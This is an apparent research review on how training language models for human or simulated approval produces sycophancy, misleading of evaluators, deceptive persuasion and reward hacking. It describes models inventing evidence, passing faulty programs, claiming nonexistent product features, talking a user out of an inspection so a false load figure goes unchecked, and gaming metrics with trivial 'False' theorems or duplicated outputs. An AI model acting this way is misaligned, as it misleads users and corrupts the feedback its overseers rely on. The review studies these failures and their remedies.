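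The reply is most convincing for the booking environment, because any user who can't see the error may thank the assistant for a ticket that doesn't exist. It is less convincing for therapy, where the result depends on how many real users reward dangerous encouragement and how clearly their messages identify them. A simulation can't estimate either, but it does show that training will teach a model to exploit such users if they exist, and that the model's existing safety training may not prevent this.

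Williams and colleagues also cited a then-recent study by other researchers that used human evaluators. They argued that paid evaluators should be harder to exploit than users because the model usually knows nothing about the individual evaluator. If models still learned to mislead evaluators, training on user feedback should be more dangerous.

### Convincing human evaluators

That study was *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024). They trained one model to answer questions about long texts and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Human evaluators then had three minutes to judge whether an answer was correct, or ten minutes for a program. They could consult the texts and run the programs, and they earned more for correct judgments.

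The reading task used two reward models, a general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and a task-specific one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments. The programming task rewarded programs for passing the two easiest available tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had usually checked programs with only two or three simple tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs accepted as correct, before and after |
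|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in every case, but the outputs became hardly any more correct. After training, the reading model invented more plausible evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programs became harder to read, and faulty ones passed the evaluators' tests more often. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model, so they hadn't become careless. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

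Many readers took this result as evidence that ordinary approval training teaches models to mislead. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the result. In the reading task, the reward model scored answers about a text it couldn't see. The model being trained saw only the beginning of the text, which in close to 90% of cases didn't contain enough information to find the answer. Since it could hardly learn to answer correctly, it could improve its score only by making its answers sound correct. The training software also cut short roughly a third of the programming problems.

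The critics repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model, but gave both models the whole text, used a newer base model and asked for the reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose above 70% and no longer fell as the reward rose. When they shortened the texts again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but accuracy still didn't fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore can't be the only explanation for the original result. The critics did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain on the other two rewards, so their correction covers only part of the study.

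The original team answered that people often have no time to check a long document, so a reward model without the text is a realistic stand-in for them, and that widely used training software often shortens inputs. This reasonably defends the experiment as a study of weak supervision, but not as evidence about training in which both the model and the rater have the information they need. The critics don't dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but their results suggest that whether a model follows it depends partly on whether it can earn approval by being right. An interface model that has the solver's figure of 31 tonnes can give the right answer, but if the rater can't see that figure, a convincing answer of 40 may earn just as much approval.

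The critique also weakens the reply about simulated users, because the simulated-user study had cited the criticized experiment as support. Micah Carroll, one of that study's two lead authors, co-wrote the critique. The therapy and booking results don't depend on the experiment, but they have lost the main evidence connecting them to real people.

### Training to win an audience

A company could also reward a model for its effect on customers or voters. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Twenty simulated people with different personalities chose between two versions of each text. El and Zou report that the models made misleading claims even though they were instructed to stay truthful.

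The two training methods were rejection fine-tuning and text feedback. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the version that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning that preceded it. Text feedback does the same and also trains the model to predict what each member of the audience thought. Both methods use the supervised training formula with fixed targets, so any pressure to please comes from how the targets are selected.

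| Share of texts with the behaviour | Qwen before | Qwen after rejection fine-tuning / text feedback | Llama before | Llama after rejection fine-tuning / text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.4% / 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.4% / 2.6% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7% | 30.0% / 29.9% | 23.0% | 24.5% / 25.0% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% | 7.0% / 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% / 6.4% |
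| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6% | 1.7% / 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.2% / 1.4% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7% | 4.0% / 4.8% | 7.8% | 6.6% / 5.5% |

El and Zou emphasise relative increases, the largest of which is the 188.6% rise in disinformation in Qwen's posts. That rise is about three percentage points in absolute terms, and most of the other changes are around one point or less. Llama's posts are an exception to the increases, because disinformation in them fell while they became more popular. Qwen's sales pitches contained more misrepresentation after training, although they were hardly more successful. So the link between success and deception is less regular than the word "bargain" suggests.

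In the same study, real people preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. Misrepresentation in that model's pitches had risen only from 2.3% to 2.6%, so most of the preference must have come from something other than false claims, such as livelier writing. This result is closer to the milder view, though a company that sent out a million such pitches would mislead about 3,000 more people.

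### Supervised fine-tuning and reward-model selection

In these experiments, deception appeared as a side effect of training for approval. Persuasion researchers more often tell a model to change someone's mind and measure how far it succeeds, which tests its ability to persuade rather than its incentive to do so. One persuasion study also compared two ways of optimising for persuasion, so it provides some evidence about training objectives.

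In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults talk to one of 19 language models about a political issue. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared the change with that in a control group.

For supervised fine-tuning, the researchers trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment. For reward-model selection, they trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the person's belief. At each turn, the system then wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the largest predicted change, which is best-of-N selection with the person's belief as the reward.

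The researchers tested both methods on versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 and 405 billion parameters. Reward-model selection raised persuasion by 2.32 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. Supervised fine-tuning raised persuasion by only 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant, and raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 points. With reward-model selection, the smaller model became about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

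This comparison favours fixed targets, even though the researchers selected them for their effect on people. In theory, such selection can reproduce the policy that approval training would have found, and it did increase misleading content in most of El and Zou's tests. The results may differ because El and Zou could identify the better texts more reliably. They had 20 judges compare two texts about the same product, while Hackenburg and colleagues could see only how much one person's opinion had changed in each conversation. Some of the "most persuasive" conversations may just have involved people who were easy to persuade.

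Reward-model selection had a smaller effect on commercial models, increasing persuasion by an average of 0.63 points. Those models' candidate replies may have been too similar for selection to matter much. Other changes in post-training had a larger effect. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.53 points lower. OpenAI has not disclosed enough about its methods for outsiders to attribute these differences to approval training.

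The number of factual claims seems to explain much of the persuasion. Conversations with more checkable claims changed opinions more, and reward-model selection added 1.15 claims per conversation. Inaccuracy looks more like a by-product than a cause, since a model told to invent information made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A reward for convincing the engineer might therefore favour an answer padded with technical statements, some of them wrong, even if false statements were no more convincing than true ones.

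Telling a model about the person it was trying to persuade, or training it on such information, added less than 1 point to its persuasiveness in every test. This is consistent with the finding about the 2% of users who are exploitable, because facts about a person may add little to an argument about housing policy but still show whether that person will reward flattery or a lie.

### AI against expert persuaders

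In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a June 2026 preprint that has since been updated, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues report 18,978 conversations in which an AI system or a human tried to persuade someone by text. AI changed political attitudes by 8.2 points more than ordinary people did, 5.9 more than professional canvassers and 4.6 more than elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

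The AI's advantage depended on speed and length. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. Even after practising against the AI and studying its replies, the debaters trailed it by 4.1 points. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero. The limit also reduced checkable claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation.

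In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, raised donations by 21.3% of the bonus compared with a neutral conversation, and canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity raised them by 6.6%. Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants from the attitude experiments five to ten months later, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. They also could not detect the effect on donations after about four and a half months.

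None of this shows that the models have an incentive to persuade, because the researchers told them which position to argue for and which strategy to use, and did not train them to persuade. An interface model could use the same ability to explain the nine-tonne gap so clearly that the engineer accepts it.

The results do show how much harm a bad incentive could cause. Participants were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up. An engineer's approval may therefore be a weak check on a long technical explanation, even though he knows more about bridges than most participants knew about policy. Shorter answers would reduce the risk but not remove it, since the AI changed opinions by nearly 10 points even with replies of about 50 words.

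## Whose approval counts, and when it is given

The engineer is a poor judge of a long technical answer partly because he rates it right after reading it, before he sees how it affects his bridge. A developer could instead get ratings from an independent rater who has the solver's result, an overseer who forecasts how useful each reply will be, or the engineer himself once he has seen the consequences, and each of them would reward different replies.

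Suppose the interface model can report the 31 tonnes, ask which grade of steel the bridge has, or tell the engineer that the analysis confirms his figure of 40 tonnes. The scores below are invented, in line with the earlier examples.

| Who rates, and when | Report 31 | Ask about the steel | Confirm 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer, at once | 6 | 4 | 9 |
| An independent rater with the solver's result | 8 | 5 | 1 |
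| An overseer forecasting usefulness | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| The engineer, after an inspection | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| The engineer, after a year in which nothing happened | 6 | 4 | 9 |

The independent rater has no attachment to the figure of 40 and can compare the reply with the solver's result. The overseer gives the question about steel the top score because the next answer depends on it. Delaying the rating helps only if the rater learns of the consequences. If no heavy lorry crosses the bridge and nobody inspects it, the engineer will be as pleased with the false answer after a year as on the first day.

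### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of a developer giving more weight to users' immediate approval is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days, blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) described the training rewards in more detail.

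In reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several weighted reward signals, which measure such things as whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. It also included fresher data and changed how the model used memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

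A modest change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the primary signal scores correcting the user 1 point higher than agreeing with him, while the thumbs ratings score agreeing 2 points higher. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and the thumbs ratings have the rest, correction leads by $0.8 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 2 = 0.4$. If the primary signal has only 60%, agreement leads by 0.2. By the reweighting theorem, training would then make agreement more common, although neither signal has changed.

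The tests before release gave little warning of sycophancy. OpenAI's standard evaluations, in areas such as maths, coding and personality, generally looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI launched the model because of the users' positive signals, and later called this the wrong decision. User trials of this kind measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so this one relied on much the same kind of approval that the update had added to training. It was therefore unlikely to expose a fault in that approval.

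The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. The model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

In its first account, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight, let more users test models before release, and offer a choice of personalities. In the second account, it promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process and to let problems such as deception or a bad personality block a launch even when user trials look good. It also said it would add an optional early testing phase, give more weight to hands-on testing, and announce even subtle updates.

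One uncontrolled case can't show which change caused the problem. Neither account compares the update with a version trained without the thumbs signal, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The case does show that a model can please users in a trial and pass a large developer's usual tests, yet be so sycophantic that the developer withdraws it within days. It is also weak evidence for the value of user feedback, since reactions from many more users over a weekend helped reveal what the trial had missed.

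### Measurements of current models

More recent models still agree too readily, though the extent depends on the model and its instructions. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. Without special instructions, it sided with the user's stated view 71.7% of the time on a set of opinion questions, where a model that ignored the user would do so about 50% of the time. Naveed and Fain also had a simulated user repeatedly press for a different answer to factual questions that invite common misconceptions.

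| Instructions to GPT-5.4-mini | Agreement with the user's stated view | Accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy before agreement | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| None | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Put agreement before accuracy | 89.5% | 8.7% |

A developer can therefore remove much of this sycophancy without retraining, although nearly a fifth of the answers were still wrong after pressure. In the experiments on in-context updating described earlier, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted users' suggestions far more often than Claude Opus 5, so two current models from one company can differ greatly. The tests used different questions and different kinds of pressure, so their figures can't be used to rank models from different companies.

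These tests use claims and opinions that the user states openly. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured whether models endorse what users have done. On average, the eleven models tested in 2025 affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also affirmed the user in 51% of a set of Reddit posts in which the forum's community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The human rate for those posts is 0% because the researchers selected them for that verdict.

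### How people respond to an assistant that takes their side

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined they had written a forum post that the community had condemned, and read a reply that either affirmed or condemned what they had done. In the third, 800 participants each spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o.

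The flattering replies affected people's judgment. In the live chats, participants who talked to the affirming model rated themselves about 1 point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than those who talked to the disapproving one. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirmation. Participants trusted a reply less when they were told it came from an AI and not a person, but it influenced them just as much.

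They also rated the quality of the affirming replies 9 to 15% higher, and trusted them 6 to 9% more where the experimenters didn't vary the stated source. In the live chats, people said they were 13% more likely to use the affirming model again. If a developer trained a model on these ratings, the reward would favour the replies that left people less willing to apologise.

However, the comparison exaggerates the reward for flattery because it includes no neutral model. A preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the instructions, under which the affirming model treated the participant's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other model treated them as the opposite. The second model therefore condemned people whatever they had done, and some of them may have been right to rate it lower. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral model because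 participants often read neutral replies as approval.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people chat briefly with three unlabelled assistants (one affirming, one neutral and one challenging), then choose which to continue with. A majority (54.6%) chose the affirming one. They were more likely than others to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging assistant more often said it gave objective advice. In another experiment, people rated the affirming assistant higher than the neutral one for emotional support, but not for practical advice or new perspectives.

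A three-week study with 1,364 people bears on OpenAI's promise to give long-term satisfaction more weight. Participants talked to an assigned assistant every other day, and those given an affirming one consistently found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards. They also became slightly less satisfied than the neutral group with their conversations with other people (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). Repeated ratings would have kept rewarding the affirming assistant, because a person who becomes less satisfied with friends is unlikely to rate a chatbot lower for it.

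Some harms of an affirming assistant look smaller when it is compared with a neutral one. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one conversation with the affirming assistant did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This doesn't contradict Cheng and colleagues, who asked people about their own conduct, but it suggests that part of the difference they found came from the comparison assistant's disapproval.

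Naveed and Fain compared the ordinary version of GPT-5.4-mini with an accuracy-first version and two versions designed to flatter. In one study, 200 people discussed policy questions with the model, and in another, 198 people used it for feedback on emails they had written. Participants rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than every other version, and trusted it less than the ordinary one. But they didn't rate either flattering version significantly above the ordinary one. The quality of the finished emails didn't differ significantly between versions. Training on such ratings would push an accurate model towards agreement, but might not push an already agreeable one any further. Each study had only about 50 people per version, so the researchers could have missed a small preference for flattery.

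Users can notice flattery when it is strong enough. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reports that participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations more sycophantic than mild ones, a very large difference. ChatGPT users in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) responded to flattery by changing their instructions or switching systems. But participants in Cheng and colleagues' study called the affirming model "objective" or "fair" about as often as the disapproving one. An engineer might likewise recognize lavish praise of his drawings as flattery but accept "about right" as a neutral summary.

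### Rating replies to one's own prompts

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that a reward favours sycophancy more when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies. Raters may prefer agreement because it seems kinder or because they share the user's mistake. The conjecture rests on the second reason, which the paper calls self-agreement. Someone who writes a prompt containing a false belief usually holds that belief, whereas an independent rater may not.

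Suppose people who share the engineer's mistake choose the agreeing reply over the correction 80% of the time, and people who don't share it choose it 40% of the time. If the engineer rates the replies himself, agreement wins 80% of the comparisons, and approval training at pressure 1 would raise the rate of agreement from 30% to about 63%. If only one independent rater in five shares the mistake, agreement wins 48%, and training lowers the rate to about 28%. But if three in five share it, agreement wins 64%, and the rate rises to 43%. Independent raters therefore help least with misconceptions they commonly share, such as a rule of thumb that every engineer learned from the same textbook.

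Shapira and colleagues did not test the conjecture, and the preference data described earlier give it mixed support. Chatbot Arena voters write their own prompts, and they strongly favoured validation of invalid moral claims. The crowd-workers behind HH-RLHF also wrote their own side of the conversation, but their preference for such validation was much weaker. The two groups differ in too many other ways for this comparison to settle the matter.

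The experiments by Cheng and colleagues weakly suggest the opposite. People rated the affirming reply 0.46 points higher in quality when they discussed their own conflicts, compared with 0.64 and 0.90 points higher when they imagined being someone else. This isn't a test either, since the imagined conflicts involved a single reply instead of a conversation, and participants were trying to take the writer's side.

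A direct test would have prompt authors and strangers rate the same pairs of replies to prompts with known answers. Researchers could then train one reward model on each set of ratings and compare how much each rewards agreement. They would also need to record what each rater believed beforehand, to distinguish raters who prefer replies that match their own beliefs from those who want to be supportive. Known answers matter because an author may have good reason to reject a correction. The engineer, for instance, may have had the steel tested and forgotten to say so.

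### Judging after the consequences

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that the main fault in ordinary approval training is that raters have to predict how useful an answer will be, and the answer can distort their prediction. They propose showing raters a simulated outcome first. Their definitions separate what the user does from what he expects to happen. In simplified notation,

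$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[U(s,z)\big], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\big[U(s,z)\big].$$

Here $z$ is the user's state of mind after the conversation, $s$ is the state of the world, and $U(s,z)$ is how well things go for him if the world is in state $s$ and he acts on $z$. In foresight, $s$ comes from his own belief $b$, which the answer may have changed. In hindsight, $s$ comes from $P$, the estimate of a simulator without access to the conversation.

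If the interface model persuades the engineer that his bridge carries 40 tonnes, he puts up a 40-tonne sign whether he gives his approval in foresight or in hindsight. In foresight, he judges the sign by his new belief and is pleased. If he judges it in hindsight, he sees what the sign leads to on a bridge that carries about 31 tonnes, and the false answer gets a lower score because it caused a decision that turned out badly. The simulator can make mistakes, but the model gains nothing by trying to influence it through the conversation.

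Liang and colleagues tested this with a shopping assistant that could see the features of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. A larger language model played the customer, simulated the outcome and chose between pairs of conversations. Buying a product that lacked a required feature scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and buying a suitable product scored up to 1, depending on its price. When the researchers trained the assistant on immediate feedback, simulated satisfaction rose while the customer's true score fell below zero. The assistant had learned to claim, for example, that a television had 8K resolution when it didn't. When they trained it on hindsight feedback, satisfaction and the true score both rose.

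They then had 200 people use the trained assistants:

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who looked only at the immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference between the two assistants. The study is strong evidence for collecting ratings in hindsight when the consequence is quick and unmistakable. Its buyers learned at once whether the product met their requirements, while people who bought nothing received no further information.

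The consequences of a wrong load limit may be slow and uncertain. Suppose the engineer would rate the false 40 a 9 if nothing went wrong and a 0 if the bridge suffered damage, and would rate the honest answer 6 either way. If the simulated period contains damage with probability $q$, the false answer averages $9(1-q)$, which is higher than 6 when $q$ is below one third. A designer can fix this by making the simulation reveal the bridge's true capacity, but then someone has to supply that figure.

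### Outcomes and multi-step reward hacking

Proponents of myopic training see the same information as a danger. In their loan-decision experiment, Farquhar and colleagues found that multi-step reward hacking returned once approval depended on outcomes, even though a frozen model completed the task. The simulated customer and simulator in hindsight training could also be frozen models, so an agent might learn to exploit them similarly.

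This can happen even though the simulator has no access to the conversation. That restriction keeps the model from changing the simulated facts about the bridge, but the model can still influence which facts the engineer discovers. In the five-reply conversation described earlier, the model first assured him that he needed no inspection, so nothing came up to contradict its later answers. If he rates that first reply after seeing how the whole project went, the assurance gets credit for the smooth progress. A myopic objective would not give it that credit.

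Myopic training has the opposite weakness. It can prevent a model from arranging a favourable outcome over several steps, but it does not prevent flattery within a single reply. Hindsight feedback can prevent a model from earning approval by creating false expectations.

An experiment could compare these training objectives on a task where the interface model can cheat in either one step or two. Simulated engineers would ask the model about bridges whose true capacities the experimenters know. The model could cheat in one step by confirming a false figure, or in two by first talking the engineer out of an inspection and then giving an answer that only an inspection would contradict. The experimenters would train copies of one model on three kinds of approval: the engineer's immediate rating, an informed overseer's forecast, and the engineer's rating after a simulated outcome. For each kind,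 they would credit a reply either with its own rating alone or with later ratings as well.

They would count each kind of cheating separately and measure success by a load test kept out of the reward. They would also need to vary how often the simulation exposed a false figure, since hindsight should work well when false figures are always exposed and poorly when they seldom are. The most informative group would be the one in which training credits each reply only with its own rating but collects that rating after the outcome. If two-step cheating stayed rare in that group, a developer could use hindsight within a myopic objective. If it became common, the outcome would be bringing back the long-term incentive, as Farquhar and colleagues warn.

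## Whether a narrow translation task with a checkable output needs approval at all

If a developer could check the interface model's output without asking whether anyone liked it, they would not have to choose a rater. This seems more feasible in the two-part design because translation is a much narrower task than giving advice. Existing translation systems provide fairly good evidence that it can work for the inward step, from request to formal problem, where compilers and solvers can do much of the checking. The evidence is weaker for the outward step, where an answer with the right figure can still mislead through what it stresses or leaves out.

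### Machine translation and learned quality scores

Machine translation systems traditionally learn from source sentences paired with human translations, which serve as fixed targets. This training scores one word at a time, while readers care about the whole translation. *RIVAL* (2025) recounts how researchers turned to reinforcement learning to address this mismatch, first rewarding BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a reference translation, and later using human feedback. Learned scores can replace the human raters. COMET, for example, learns to predict the ratings that people gave to translations in past competitions, as *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) explains. Training against such a score is approval-based reinforcement learning with a reward model. However, the raters judge whether a translation matches its source, and they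 usually have no reason to prefer one meaning over another.

In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) trained LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, an open model that covers about 100 languages, without any human translations. A learned metric called MetricX scored each output from −25 to 0 by comparing it with the source sentence. When this score was the only reward, the model learned to write in the wrong language. The researchers then added a check on the language and a measure of how well the words matched.

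| Reward used in training | Outputs in the wrong language | Average length in tokens | Word overlap with human translation | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.67% | 83 | 15.73 | 65.73 |
| MetricX only | 92.43% | 40 | 1.47 | 0.01 |
| MetricX and language check | 3.96% | 79 | 12.38 | 70.84 |
| MetricX, language check and word matching | 4.44% | 65 | 18.11 | 70.25 |

The word-overlap and learned scores are averages for translation from seven test languages. The human translations averaged 62 tokens. The learned score in the table comes from a different model, xCOMET, and outputs in the wrong language get the minimum score. After the researchers added the language check, the learned score rose by 5 points, but word overlap fell below its starting level. Liu and colleagues attribute the fall to padding.

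Padding can change what a text implies. One English sentence said that USA Gymnastics wanted to make the sport as safe as possible. A Chinese version added that athletes could then train and compete without worrying about safety. MetricX failed to detect the addition and scored the translation −2.05, close to the top of the scale. An interface model trained on a similar score could add a reassuring clause to a structural result with almost no penalty.

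In early experiments, a much smaller model learned to game MetricX by writing every translation twice. MetricX can also score an output against a reference, and it apparently treated the second copy as the reference.

The repaired reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} -25 & \text{if the language is wrong,} \\ q + 20F & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where $q$ is the MetricX score, $P$ is the share of the translation's words that match a source word, and $R$ is the share of the source's words that have a match. If a translation matches all 10 words of its source but adds 6 more, $P$ is 0.625 and $F$ about 0.77, so it loses 4.6 points compared with an exact match. If it leaves out one word, $F$ is about 0.95 and it loses 1 point, even if the word was "not". The matching term counts words without weighing them, so any heavier penalty for reversing the meaning has to come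 from $q$.

The repaired reward improved the translations. From Azerbaijani to Portuguese, people preferred the trained model's version in 42% of comparisons and the original model's in 24%. From English to Kannada, they preferred the trained model's in 51% and the original's in 10%. Liu and colleagues also used the reward to pick the best of 32 translations and trained a copy of the model on these as fixed targets. Across all the tests, average word overlap rose from 17.27 to 18.82 with this supervised training and to 19.49 with reinforcement learning. Both methods relied on the learned score, so the results don't show how either compares with training on good human translations, which are scarce for many of these languages. A developer of an interface model faces less of a shortage because a program can generate the training pairs.

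### From mathematics into Lean

An advantage of translating into a formal language is that a compiler can reject badly formed output. In *FormaRL*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) compared supervised training with reinforcement learning for translating mathematical statements into Lean. The supervised model learned from 25,200 statements paired with translations. The reinforcement learning model learned from 859 statements without translations. It received a reward of 1 if the compiler accepted its output and a language model judged that the meaning matched, and 0 otherwise. The table gives the results for one base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

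| Test | Supervised: compiles / also passes meaning check | Reinforcement learning: compiles / also passes meaning check |
|---|---|---|
| School and competition problems (miniF2F) | 88.3% / 56.4% | 81.6% / 57.6% |
| Undergraduate problems (ProofNet) | 35.9% / 18.9% | 35.6% / 26.2% |
| New undergraduate problems (uproof), one try | 20.4% / 7.5% | 18.6% / 9.6% |
| New undergraduate problems (uproof), sixteen tries | 63.6% / 21.2% | 66.7% / 33.6% |

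Reinforcement learning preserved meaning better in every test, though in most tests its statements compiled slightly less often. Another model had written the formal half of the 25,200 pairs, so some of the fixed targets were probably wrong. The result therefore doesn't show that reinforcement learning beats training on accurate pairs.

Each half of the reward was easy to exploit on its own. When the researchers rewarded only compiling, the model answered every problem with a theorem that stated just "False". These answers all compiled, but none matched the problem. When they rewarded only meaning, the model copied the English text of the problem into its answer. Its outputs then passed the meaning check 75% of the time but compiled only 0.27%.

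The meaning check is a kind of approval, with a language model as the rater. When Huang and colleagues reviewed samples by hand, they accepted 38.8% of the compiling statements from the model trained by reinforcement learning, while a language model accepted 50.4%. The difference was about as large for a system trained on pairs (25.0% against 37.4%), so they found no evidence that reinforcement learning had led the model to exploit the checker.

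Harder selection would probably expose more of the checker's mistakes. On the undergraduate problems, the smallest checker rejected 79.68% of deliberately wrong translations. If a system submits eight wrong translations and the checker's errors are independent, the checker rejects all eight with probability $0.7968^8 \approx 16\%$ and accepts at least one 84% of the time. Developers can train better checkers, as *CriticLean* (2025) does with reinforcement learning. But people find the task hard too. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes ReForm, a system whose developers found substantial rates of error in meaning even among human experts.

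### When the judge errs more often than the translator

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured how much compilation rates overstate the success of translation into Lean, using 227 statements from university textbooks. They accepted a translation if it compiled and two language models each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. An agent built on GPT-5.2, which could search Lean's library and repair its own errors, produced translations that compiled for 87.2% of the 227 statements, but accepted translations for only 57.7%. Human reviewers confirmed that 54 of the 67 translations that compiled but were rejected were wrong.

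The compiler's feedback helped create this gap. Letting the agent see compiler errors raised the share of statements that compiled by 49 points on average, but the share accepted by only 27. Nobody trained the agent on this feedback. It just kept repairing each statement until it compiled, and the repairs sometimes changed the statement's meaning.

One textbook statement is that a nonempty set of $n \times n$ matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. Lean's library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets the formal conditions without containing the identity. The Lean translation is therefore false, although it reads just like the original. One of the two judging models gave it 10 out of 10, and the three human reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2.

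Newer models make far fewer mistakes of this kind. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, working without tools, wrote statements that compiled about 95% of the time, and GPT-5.2, the only judge, accepted 83% of each model's total. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol then reviewed the 54 rejections and classed only 4 as translation errors. They attributed the rest to the judge, to defects in the textbook statements, or to both. These numbers may overstate the new models' accuracy, since Opus 5.5 reviewed its own work, nobody reviewed the accepted statements, and the textbooks are public.

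If the result holds, it changes what a judge's reward would teach. Let $e$ be the share of a model's compiling statements that are wrong, $f$ the share of faithful statements that the judge rejects, and $m$ the share of wrong ones that it accepts. The share of rejections that are real errors is then

$$\frac{e(1-m)}{e(1-m) + (1-e)f}.$$

With $f$ and $m$ both at 10%, 79% of the judge's rejections are correct when the translator is wrong 30% of the time, but only 8% are correct when it is wrong 1% of the time. A strong translator trained on this judge's verdicts would mostly be penalized for faithful statements that the judge found unusual. It could therefore learn the judge's preferences even though no user ever rated an answer.

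### False requests and silent repairs

If a user asks for a proof of a false statement, a faithful translation gives a false formal problem, which the interface model has to handle. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) tested how chat models respond to such requests without a solver. The researchers altered 504 problems from 2025 mathematics competitions so that each asked for a proof of something plausible but false. A language model drafted the changes, and an International Mathematical Olympiad medallist checked them. GPT-5, the best of the ten models, produced a "proof" of the false statement 29.0% of the time, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so 70.2% of the time. Newer models may do better.

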